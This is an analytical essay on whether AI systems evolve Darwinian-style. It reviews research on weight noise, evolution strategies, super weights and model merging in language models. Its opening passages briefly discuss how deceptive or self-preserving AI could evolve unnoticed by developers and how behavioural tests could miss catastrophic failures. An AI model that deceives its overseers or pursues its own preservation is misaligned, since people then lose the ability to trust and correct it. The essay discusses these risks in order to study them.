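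Although they expect AI to evolve, they also warn indirectly of hidden jumps in behavior. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong because people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave in tests, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Two versions could then look almost the same to a tester but behave very differently in some untested situation.

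Boudry's essay is also almost entirely about who controls selection and reproduction. He comes close to the landscape question when he claims that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He and Friederich had earlier written that deceptive AI could evolve by Darwinian selection only if each generation became slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it. Both claims assume that dangerous traits accumulate slowly. On a rugged landscape, a small change might produce a dangerous model all at once. Boudry and Friederich would not call that natural selection, but they acknowledge that the distinction would be little consolation in a catastrophe.

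A week after the reply, PNAS published the letter by Rana and Singh, who ask for measurable thresholds. They would assess whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or weights persist in later versions, how it produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. These are sensible checks for a regulator, but a system could have all five properties and still produce mostly broken offspring. It would then count as evolvable under their assessment, even though selection could produce little improvement.

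### The facts on which the views part

Some of this disagreement is about definitions, such as whether artificial selection counts as natural selection. The rest depends on facts about AI models and the people who make and buy them.

The most basic question is what happens when someone slightly changes a trained model's weights. If nearly all small changes did serious damage, engineers would have to find improvements in some other way. If many did not, there would be one less reason to think that developers have to leap, though Boudry and Friederich could still be right that they can.

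An open question about recombination is whether merging two good models often produces another good one, and how closely related they must be. Müller and colleagues' genetic comparison is strongest if distant lineages can exchange parts. If only close relatives can, separate lineages might still share code, data and ideas, the kind of borrowing Boudry and Friederich describe.

Rare sudden changes in behaviour are compatible with both views (see the footnote on Hox genes). The important questions are how often small changes to a model or its training cause them, and whether an apparent jump in capability is real or results from how researchers measured it.

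The case for leaps should be strongest for redesign. If this view is right, engineers' large changes to architectures and training methods should work much more often than blind changes of the same size. Evidence that most successful designs are modest variations on earlier ones, found after many failed attempts, would count against this view.

The market's response is a separate matter. Hendrycks expects better-adapted AIs to spread faster, and Boudry and Friederich ask which traits buyers and regulators will reward. Neither account shows how much a slight advantage helps in the market.

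A rugged landscape would be a reason to replace selection with design only if designers could foresee what lies across a fitness valley. With that foresight, they could cross valleys that stop selection by small steps. The opacity of neural networks gives some reason to doubt that designers have it, as does the success of genetic algorithms on problems that defeat deliberate design.

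## Small changes to a trained model's weights

Researchers have directly tested the effects of small changes to a trained model's weights, mostly by adding random noise. Large language models usually tolerate a small amount of noise, and some altered copies do better than the original at a particular task. Larger amounts ruin the model, and in several models, changing a tiny number of weights does the same. These tests grew out of older loss landscape research into whether a path of good networks connects two separately trained networks.

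### The loss barrier between two networks

Take two networks with the same architecture, and write θ₁ and θ₂ for their complete lists of weights. The mixture (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ is the first network when α = 0, the second when α = 1, and a weighted average of the two in between. If L is the loss, the loss barrier between them is

max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

If the two networks have losses of 2.0 and 2.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 3.5, the barrier is 1.4. A barrier of zero means that no mixture on the straight line has a higher loss than the worse network.

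In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found that independently trained networks often have a high loss barrier on the straight line between their weights but a low-loss path that curves around it. This property, called mode connectivity, contradicted the natural guess that good networks sit in separate pits. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe one way to find such a path. The curve starts at θ₁, bends towards a third set of weights and ends at θ₂, and training adjusts the third set until the loss is low all the way along. This search is given both endpoints in advance, whereas a population changing blindly is not and would follow the same route only by luck.

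Frankle and colleagues (2020) then found that networks which share the early part of their training need no curve, because a straight line between them already has low loss. In evolutionary terms, they have a recent common ancestor. Song and Zheng consider a shared starting point the most important factor for large language models too, since fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way (which is why developers can often average fine-tuned models). They give a bound that shows how distance matters. If M is the greatest curvature of the loss, the loss halfway between two networks exceeds the average of their own losses by at most

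(M/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights. Halving the distance cuts the possible rise to a quarter. The bound is only as useful as M is small, and language models have some directions in which the loss rises extremely steeply, so in practice it explains the tendency better than it guarantees the result.

### The same network in a different order

Part of the barrier between independently trained networks comes from the way they store their weights. Let relu(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let network A compute

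f(x) = 1·relu(x) + 2·relu(−x)

Network A has two hidden units, the intermediate steps of its calculation, and each outputs 0 when its weighted input is negative. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has an input weight of −1 and an output weight of 2. Network B has the same units in the opposite order. Both networks output 1 for an input of 1 and 2 for an input of −1.

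Averaging A and B position by position gives each unit an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, A and B both have a loss of 0, while their average has a loss of (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. This is also the barrier, because the loss along the line between A and B is highest at the halfway point. Putting B's units into A's order before averaging makes the two lists of weights identical, so the average computes f again.

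A layer of n hidden units has n! possible orders, all of which compute the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷, so two networks trained from different random starts will practically never have their units in matching orders. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) developed Git Re-Basin, a method that looks for the order in which one network's units best match the other's. Song and Zheng explain that finding this order is an assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job at the lowest total cost, which standard algorithms can solve.

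Reordering can match units only if both networks have units that do roughly the same job, and Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that straight paths do not connect networks that rely on fundamentally different features. Even well-matched units may produce signals of different typical sizes, so the averaged network passes unusual values from layer to layer. Jordan and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by rescaling the signals after matching the units. The mathematical guarantees that Song and Zheng cite cover sufficiently wide two-layer networks, which are far simpler than a language model.

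Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have a further symmetry. They decide which earlier words are relevant by comparing two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, and rotating both lists in the same way does not change any comparison. Reordering units does not undo a rotation. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that these extra symmetries may bring equivalent versions of a model closer together, but they leave the idea for future work.

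### Neutral paths and high dimension

The example also shows how spare hidden units can provide a path around a barrier. If A and B each have a third hidden unit with an output weight of 0, that unit has no effect, so its input weight in A can change to 1 without changing the output. Its output weight t can then rise gradually from 0 to 1 while the first unit's output weight falls as 1 − t, and together they still contribute relu(x). The first unit then has no effect, so its input weight can change to −1. In the same way, it can then replace the second unit, and the second unit can replace the spare. This turns A into B with the correct output at every point, although the straight line between them still has a barrier of 2.5.

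Biologists call a genetic change neutral if it leaves fitness the same. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2026) cites work by Gavrilets showing that fitness landscapes with very many dimensions contain large networks of nearly neutral genotypes, which connect genotypes that are far apart. Frank compares the fitness landscape to the surface of training error in machine learning. He argues that in both, many solutions may do equally well in familiar conditions but differ in new ones. If so, a change to a model's weights that leaves its loss the same may still affect its competitive success when customers use it for something new. The article is theoretical and presents no new data.

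Mode connectivity is good evidence that neutral change is possible, but adaptation needs steps that improve fitness. A completely flat landscape is perfectly continuous and has a level path between any two points, but selection can achieve nothing there because no variant is fitter than another. Neutral change can help indirectly by bringing a population within one step of improvements, but only if improvements exist and the population finds them.

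The number of weights in a model affects the odds of finding improvements through random changes. If someone adds an independent random number of typical size σ to each of d weights, the whole change has a length of about σ√d, but its component in any one fixed direction is only about σ. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so that component is only about 1/84,000 of the total length. This protects the model from the few directions that would ruin it. It would also make improvement through random changes hopeless if only one direction improved the model, whereas a gradient would supply a good direction immediately. Random changes can improve a large model only if a great many directions are at least slightly useful.

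### How much noise a language model tolerates

Chen and colleagues added such noise to several language models and tested the altered models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. The noise was Gaussian, meaning it was drawn from a bell curve, and σ is its standard deviation. They scored each model on whether its answers were right or, in the safety tests, safe. Scores hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin.

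The most detailed figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights. Its safety score stayed constant up to noise of σ = 0.001, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores up to 0.0015. Its programming score started at 0.88 and fell to 0.86 at σ = 0.002, 0.80 at 0.003, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Noise therefore begins to harm this model's programming at around σ = 0.002.

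Those figures do not carry over directly to other models. The half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 had no clear basin, while the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Mistral's 8-billion model, unlike the Qwen and Llama models, had a much narrower basin for safety than for basic abilities. The same σ is also a larger disturbance to a model with smaller weights. Chen and colleagues also claim that at σ = 0.01 more than 90 per cent of directions leave the 7-billion model's safety score unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the score stays constant only up to 0.001.

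The sharp edge of the basin depends partly on how the researchers measured performance. When they used the probabilities that the model assigned to words, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.7 will usually still choose it if noise lowers the probability to 0.6, so its answer stays the same until another word becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues think this threshold doesn't fully explain the basin, because noisy models often phrased their working differently and still reached the right answer. In either case, probabilities seem to change more smoothly with the weights than correctness does, and correctness is closer to what matters to a customer who needs working code.

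Chen and colleagues also looked for the most damaging direction in which to change the weights. A step in that direction, no longer than the smallest random step they tested, destroyed all the abilities they measured. This is compatible with their results for random steps, because a random step of the same length moves the weights about 84,000 times less far in that direction. Most small changes to a large model's weights leave it working about as well as before, but a few very small ones stop it from working at all.

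Developers can widen the basin. Chen and colleagues trained small models by computing each update on a copy with noise added to its weights, which favours weights whose neighbours also perform well. Later fine-tuning did less damage to what these models had learned. They also found that basins widened during ordinary training. However, Springer and colleagues (2025) reported that training language models for too long makes them more sensitive to noise, so longer training may not always make the landscape around a model smoother.

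### Random changes that improve a model

Noise that does no harm only establishes that many changes are neutral. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random changes help. They define solution density as the probability that a model with Gaussian noise scores at least m points higher than the original:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task, θ is the list of weights and ε is the noise. The experiment used 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with σ = 0.005. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the copies of the half-billion-parameter model matched or beat the original, but 64 per cent of the copies of the 32-billion-parameter model did. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 per cent for the smaller model to 60 per cent for the larger one.

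The smallest model was therefore at a local peak on GSM8K, as far as this kind of change could show, and the largest was not. But these percentages overstate the evidence for improvement. A change that altered some answers without affecting the model's real ability would raise its score on a limited set of questions about as often as it lowered it. Counting ties, slightly more than half of such neutral changes would match or beat the original, so a figure of 60 or 64 per cent is close to what neutral changes alone would produce.

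Better evidence comes from choosing copies on one set of questions and testing them on another. Gan and Isola typically made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scored them on 200 training examples, kept the best 50 and answered each test question by a vote among them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.8 to 76.4 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent for one with 3 billion. Voting accounts for part of the gain, since it also helps models trained in other ways. The single best copy also clearly beat the original, but by less. When the researchers trained a single model of each size on the 50 copies' answers, it kept most of the gain, with scores of 74.9 and 84.3 per cent.

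Some of the improvement was superficial. In an analysis of the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, corrected formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points and newly solved problems for 12.3. In the formatting cases, the original model had worked out the right number but had not put it in the required place. Formatting can affect competitive success, since a customer's software may reject a badly formatted answer, but correcting it is a much smaller achievement than better reasoning. The method also improved OLMo3-7B, whose public training data and recipe contain no step that trains the model to hide abilities. Gan and Isola cite this in response to the worry that noise might merely release abilities hidden by such training.

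A later replication, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), found more modest results. For each of 18 models, it made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise sizes and re-scored 20 of the copies. On GSM8K, an average of one in five re-scored copies improved on the original. The re-scored copies were a small selection, so this isn't the share of all random changes that help. The study set the noise for each model according to how far it shifted the model's internal signals, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

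Gan and Isola's results are in some tension with the basins that Chen and colleagues measured. Noise of σ = 0.005 roughly halved the programming score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, yet most copies of the 32-billion-parameter model with the same noise did at least as well as the original in mathematics. The larger model's wider basin may explain much of the difference, and programming also had one of the narrower basins. The same amount of noise can evidently come close to ruining one of a model's skills while leaving another intact.

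Most of the improved copies were specialists, which is a problem for quasi-independence, Lewontin's requirement that a characteristic can often improve without offsetting damage elsewhere. Gan and Isola tested 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing, and found that the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, especially in larger models. Suppose that a random change has a 60 per cent chance of at least matching the original on each task, and that the results for different tasks are independent. The chance of matching it on all seven is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent, so a population of 500 could easily include such a copy. For 50 tasks, the chance is about one in 120 billion. Real tasks overlap, so the true odds must be better, but random improvement should still be much easier for a model sold for one skill than for a general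 assistant.

Gan and Isola's method also depends on earlier training. It achieved almost nothing with untrained networks or with a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that has about 0.1 billion weights. In a much simpler experiment, they trained small networks to continue curves and then looked for noisy copies that could continue a straight line. Many copies of a network that had learned several kinds of curve behaved in usefully different ways. Small changes to an untrained network had hardly any effect, and noise could not improve a network trained only on straight lines because it was already so good. Good variants near a trained model may therefore come from the variety of its training data. The number of good variants also seems limited, because the benefit of more copies and larger models levelled off in their tests. They think further progress may require searching farther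 from the trained model, where good variants could again be rare.

### Accumulating small changes

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested whether small improvements can accumulate over many rounds. They used an evolution strategy, an old family of search methods based on random variation. Each round makes N noisy copies of the current model and scores them. It then moves the model a little towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones:

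new θ = old θ + a × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the average of the round, and a sets the size of the step. The variation is blind, as it is in natural selection among organisms, but every copy contributes to a single offspring in proportion to its relative score. Copies that score below average also contribute, by moving the weights away from their noise.

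Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per round, with σ = 0.001, for 500 rounds. They trained seven models on 200 Countdown problems and tested them on 2,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same models with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategy |
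|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy raised the models' scores by 36.4 percentage points on average. This is the strongest evidence here that small blind changes to a language model can add up, although it comes from one narrow task. Some of the gain may again come from learning the expected format, especially for models that started near zero.

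With a = 0.0005 and N = 30, each round moves a typical weight by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009. If successive moves are unrelated, 500 rounds move it by about √500 times as much, or 0.002. Random noise of roughly that size begins to lower the programming score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Qiu and colleagues found that the weight changes in most of their models were nearly indistinguishable from a random walk. The models seem to have drifted a long way in directions that made little difference, and moved much less in useful ones.

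Qiu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give shorter answers, in four runs with different random seeds. The final rewards varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 or 0.008 depending on the settings, compared with roughly 0.04 to 0.06 for GRPO. On a very rugged landscape, separate climbs would tend to stop at local peaks of different heights, so the similar rewards suggest that this climb was fairly smooth. The evidence is limited because there were only four runs and the task was easy.

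They nevertheless suspect that the landscape is jagged at small scales. A reward for the final answer can jump when a single word changes, and they suggest that averaging over many noisy copies smooths out the jumps. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this. If they are right, continuity depends on the search method as well as the model, because a population spread over a small region could climb a slope too uneven for a single lineage that accepts or rejects one mutation at a time.

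The small population surprised researchers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a follow-up that compares evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, notes that many had assumed they would need thousands of copies per round. That assumption may still hold for training a model from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, needs large populations.

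*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) imitated Darwinian evolution more closely. It kept a population of 32 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Over 50 generations, it mutated the adapters with Gaussian noise, sometimes averaged two of them, and selected for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It made the mutations larger if more than a fifth of the offspring were better than their parents, and smaller if fewer were. The median score on RewardBench, a test of how well a model's judgements match human preferences, was 75.5 per cent, compared with 75.0 for the best gradient method. The evolved adapters also covered a wider range of preferences (82.5 against 70.0 per cent). Mutation and selection thus produced adapters about as good as those from gradient training within the same computing budget, but the number of weights changed was less than 1 per cent of the number in the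 model.

### Super weights

The most striking exception to this tolerance is the super weight, a single weight whose removal makes a language model drastically worse. Yu and colleagues (2025) identified such weights, and Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Setting the super weights of OLMo-7B to zero raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Perplexity also rose sharply in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

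Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five other models and conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they chose the weights differently in those models. In the five models that collapsed, they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had located by tracing unusually large internal signals. In the others, they used the largest weights. Their result shows that a large weight isn't necessarily critical, but the five unaffected models might still have super weights elsewhere.

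Super weights are compatible with the noise experiments because setting a weight to zero and adding noise are different variation operators. If a super weight has a value of 1, noise with σ = 0.001 would have to be a thousand times its typical size to cancel it, which will never happen in practice. Yet the noise moves a 7-billion-parameter model a distance of about 84 in weight space, compared with 1 for the deletion. The noise is usually harmless even though it moves the model much farther than the ruinous deletion, so distance in weight space is a poor guide to how similar two models are in fitness.

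Even deleting weights is usually safe if the critical ones remain. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found that developers can remove the smallest 30 to 50 per cent of a model's weights without retraining it. Random deletion would be riskier. If a model had nine super weights, deleting a random 1 per cent of its weights would have a 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent, chance of removing at least one. Selection would eliminate copies that lost one, as it does organisms with a lethal mutation.

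## Merging models as a test of compatibility between lineages

Merging tests the landscape between models, since a merged model's weights usually lie between those of its parents, while adding noise or deleting weights tests the landscape close to one model. Merging often works for a few specialists lightly trained from the same base model. It often fails for larger groups, for specialists that have moved far from the base, and for models that have learned contradictory ways of answering the same question.

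### Averaging, task vectors, TIES and DARE

Averaging weights requires parents with the same architecture. Rather than average whole models, developers often work with the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model. The list of these changes is called a task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

A merge adds the task vectors together, multiplies them by a scaling factor λ, and applies the result to the base:

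θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

If λ = 1/n, this gives the plain average of the n models. Suppose that a base model has only three weights, and that developers fine-tune one copy for mathematics and another for programming:

| Change from the base | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.02 |
| Programming model | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
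| Plain average | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.005 |
| TIES merge | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0 |

Both models changed weight 1 in the same direction, so the average is a reasonable compromise. They changed weight 2 in opposite directions, so the average keeps only a third of the change that helped with mathematics and moves the weight the wrong way for programming. Researchers call this interference.

Yadav and colleagues introduced TIES in 2023 to reduce interference. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, which here leaves out weight 3. It then chooses a sign for each remaining weight by adding up the changes. For weight 2 the sum is +0.4, so the sign is positive. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the chosen sign, so it keeps the mathematics model's full change to weight 2 and discards the programming model's.

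DARE (Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets a randomly chosen share p of each task vector's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the mathematics model's change to weight 2 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming +6.0, so its average is still +0.6. Both models' changes to the same weight are kept only one time in a hundred, so they rarely conflict. The method works only if fine-tuning spreads each skill over many redundant changes, so that keeping a random tenth of them and scaling those up has much the same effect as keeping them all.

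### What a successful average shows

When the average of two models works, a variant midway between them performs well enough for selection to keep it and build on it. Tests at other mixing proportions can extend this finding to the whole line between the parents. But training moved both parents in directions that were useful for something, so a successful merge doesn't show that a random change of the same size would have worked.

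It also provides little evidence about regions far from the parents' shared origin. Fine-tuned models usually stay near their base, where the original training had already reached good performance, and plain averages of independently trained networks usually fail. Many successful merges within Alibaba's Qwen family would be evidence about the region around a Qwen base model, but hardly any about the region between Qwen and Meta's Llama.

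Müller and colleagues compared merging to genetic exchange, but the comparison is limited because weight averaging, unlike gene exchange among bacteria, works mainly between closely related models.

### Model soups and evolutionary merging

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which are averages of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. A uniform soup includes every version. A greedy soup starts with one version and tries the others in turn, keeping each only if it lowers the error on held-out examples. Song and Zheng report that greedy soups consistently beat uniform soups and the individual models on several tests, including ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

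In 2024, Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ways to merge models. According to Guo and colleagues, the search covered both the models' weights and the "data flow", the route an input takes through layers from different models. The search produced language models that were among the best of their time without further training.

Both methods test candidate merges and reject the poor ones, so their results show that people can find good merges, but not how common good merges are.

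### When merging fails

Equally accurate parents can differ in how well they merge. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image-recognition networks with various settings, averaged each pair's weights, and compared the merged networks with the single ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, merging gained a median of 1.2 percentage points for networks trained with a learning rate of 0.2 and 0.2 points for those trained with a rate of 0.01, although single networks from both groups could reach about 75 per cent accuracy.

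The learning rate is the size of each training step. Its effect on merging depended on two other settings, the batch size (how many examples the program uses for each step) and momentum (how far each step continues in the direction of earlier ones). The three settings combine into a measure of how noisy the training is:

noise scale = learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum))

Halving the batch size has the same effect on the noise scale as doubling the learning rate. The gain from merging rose with the noise scale up to a point and then fell. Higher learning rates also helped merging in a two-layer language model. These gains are small and the networks tiny, so the study can't show that training noise decides the outcome of merging for large models. It does show that compatibility depends on how developers trained the parent models and can't be determined from their scores.

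Merges of large language models can fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, studied 22 merges across four model families and found that seven performed substantially worse than the base model. In one, they merged the mathematics and programming versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The parents scored 84.4 and 81.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the model made by simply averaging their weights scored 22.0. Over six tests, the parents averaged 61.5 and 64.8 per cent and the merged model 49.5. Merging them with TIES instead raised the average to 61.1, still below both parents.

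Lee and colleagues measure interference as the variance of the parents' changes to each weight. In the example of two task vectors, it is 0.01 for weight 1, where the parents roughly agree, and 0.16 for weight 2. Averaged over the weights and combined with the number of parents, it gives a score for the disturbance that a merge causes:

score = merge coefficient × √(interference / number of parents)

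The merge coefficient sets how strongly the averaged changes apply. A threshold on this score identified five of the seven destructive merges and flagged none of the other 15. The researchers then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 further merges in advance. The parents' changes tended to have opposite signs less often in destructive merges, even though this is the conflict TIES tries to resolve.

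They also built a repair method, PRISM, which averages the task vectors and then removes or shrinks the changes that look like noise. Its merge of the two Qwen models averaged 67.8 per cent on the six tests, higher than either parent. But on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, it scored 30.2 per cent, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics parent. PRISM prevents collapse partly by keeping the merged model close to the base, which also discards much of what the specialists learned.

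More parents make a good compromise harder to find. Suppose that each parent produces a different internal signal for the same input. If two signals are a distance Δ apart, the best compromise lies halfway between them, and its squared distance from each is Δ²/4. For n signals that are all Δ apart, the squared distance rises to

Δ² × (n − 1)/2n

With eight parents this is 7Δ²/16, and it approaches Δ²/2 as the number of parents grows. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) use the same worst case to derive a limit for merging in general in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*.

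Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on eight language tasks, then merged the eight resulting specialists from each base. Under plain averaging, the merged models scored on average 14 to 29 per cent lower, in relative terms, than the relevant specialists. Losses varied widely by task. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent, but accuracy at identifying what a pronoun refers to fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. Random guessing would get about half of the pronoun questions right, so the merged model gave systematically wrong or unusable answers. The same tasks tended to suffer under each of five merging methods.

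Larger models did not reliably merge better. Song and Zheng say that larger models generally merge better, and the average loss in Google's T5 family fell from 29 per cent for the smallest model to 20 per cent for the largest. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, the loss rose from 13.7 per cent with 3 billion weights to 17.4 per cent with 7 billion and 19.0 per cent with 14 billion.

Cao and colleagues found that differences between the parents' internal signals were associated with failed merges, while conflicts between their weights hardly were. Lee and colleagues' score nevertheless succeeded using only weights. This may be because the size of the disagreement between weights matters even where the proportion of conflicting weights does not. Lee and colleagues' score doubles if every task vector doubles in length, whereas Cao and colleagues' weight measures were all ratios or angles, which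 stay the same.

### Merged specialists and blending inheritance

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) treats merging as sexual reproduction and tests the comparison with simulations, small neural networks and language models. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, directed AI models that wrote the code and ran the experiments.

Sex can speed up adaptation because useful mutations that arose in different individuals can end up in one descendant. Biologists call this the Fisher–Muller effect. To look for it in language models, Gilestro trained three adapters on the same base, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and merged them. He repeated the experiment with several training seeds, which change the random choices made during training. The scores are the shares of correct answers across all three kinds of task:

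| Base model | Seeds | Best specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 5 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The merged models exceeded every parent overall. For the smallest model, the evidence was stronger for TIES (p = 0.006) than for the plain average, which won in four of the five seeds (p = 0.09). The comparison also favours models with broad ability, because each specialist had trained for only one of the three kinds of task. In SmolLM2, the merged model scored 0.32 on its weakest kind of task, compared with 0.13 for the best specialist.

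Merging lost its advantage on deliberately harder tasks. The model made by averaging the 7-billion-weight specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist. Routing, Gilestro's term for keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one, scored 0.50. With SmolLM2, the averaged model scored 0.17 and routing 0.33, and the averaged model scored below the best specialist in every seed. These merges produced useful generalists when the tasks were easy, but they diluted skills that were hard to learn.

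Gilestro compares this dilution with an objection to Darwin that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised in 1867. Jenkin argued that if offspring were an average of their parents, a rare favourable trait would be halved at every cross and soon vanish. Mendel's discovery that genes are passed on whole resolved the objection.

In Gilestro's mathematical version of blending inheritance, a child model learns from the average of its parents' outputs. Suppose that a rare skill appears in one out of 2,000 outputs from a parent that has it, and that the child trains on 200 outputs. If the child's only parent has the skill, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it appears in the child's training data. If each potential parent has a 50 per cent chance of having the skill, the chance for a child of one random parent is about 5 per cent. With two random parents, both have the skill a quarter of the time,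 which gives a 10 per cent chance. Exactly one has it half the time, which gives a 5 per cent chance because the other parent's outputs dilute it. The overall chance is again about 5 per cent, so adding a second parent does not make the child more likely to encounter the skill.

The result applies to rare skills; averaging is safer for skills common enough that the child sees several examples. It also describes averages of outputs and extends to averages of weights only by analogy, although a change found in one of n parents shrinks to 1/n of its size in their plain average. TIES comes closer to Mendelian inheritance, since it passed on the +0.6 in the numerical example intact.

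### Lineages that can no longer merge

Populations of organisms become separate species when they can no longer produce healthy offspring together. Gilestro asked whether models lose the ability to merge because they drift apart or because they learn conflicting conventions for answering the same kind of question.

He first used small image classifiers. When two of them learned the same task from different random starts, aligning their hidden units reduced the loss barrier between them from 0.04 to 0.001. The barrier stayed at about 0.50 even after alignment when the two had learned contradictory labels for the same images. As the share of contradictory labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

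Drift alone did not make networks incompatible. Gilestro trained pairs of networks on different image classes, with no contradiction between the two tasks, for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared ancestor had trained. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 overall, but the network made by averaging the two scored 0.955 regardless of how long they had trained apart.

Language models gave similar results in three seeds. Gilestro taught two specialists to sort a list in opposite directions in response to an ambiguous request. At full conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on this task, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25. For specialists trained on unrelated skills, training for 12 passes through the data instead of one improved their merge from 0.76 to 0.95. In a further test with 39 pairs of specialists, merging tended to do more damage when the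 parents disagreed more often on the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.45). The damage had no detectable relationship with the distance between the parents' weight changes.

Gilestro concludes that lineages become incompatible when their conventions conflict, not merely when they diverge. His experiments support this for adapters and small networks, but Lee and colleagues provide a counterexample with models that diverge further. They trained one copy of a base model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, which have no obvious conflict in conventions. Further training at a higher learning rate made each copy better in its own field, but averaging the two became destructive, as Lee and colleagues' score had predicted. Adapters change the base model much less than this kind of training can, so Gilestro's lineages may not have diverged enough to show this effect.

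One of his own experiments also fits the conclusion poorly. Three lineages of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model each learned six skills, one per generation, in different orders. Merging helped early on, because each partner had skills that the other lacked. But in lineages that merged with a contemporary in every generation, accuracy then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that never merged finished at about 0.80. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier did less harm, with a final score of 0.66.

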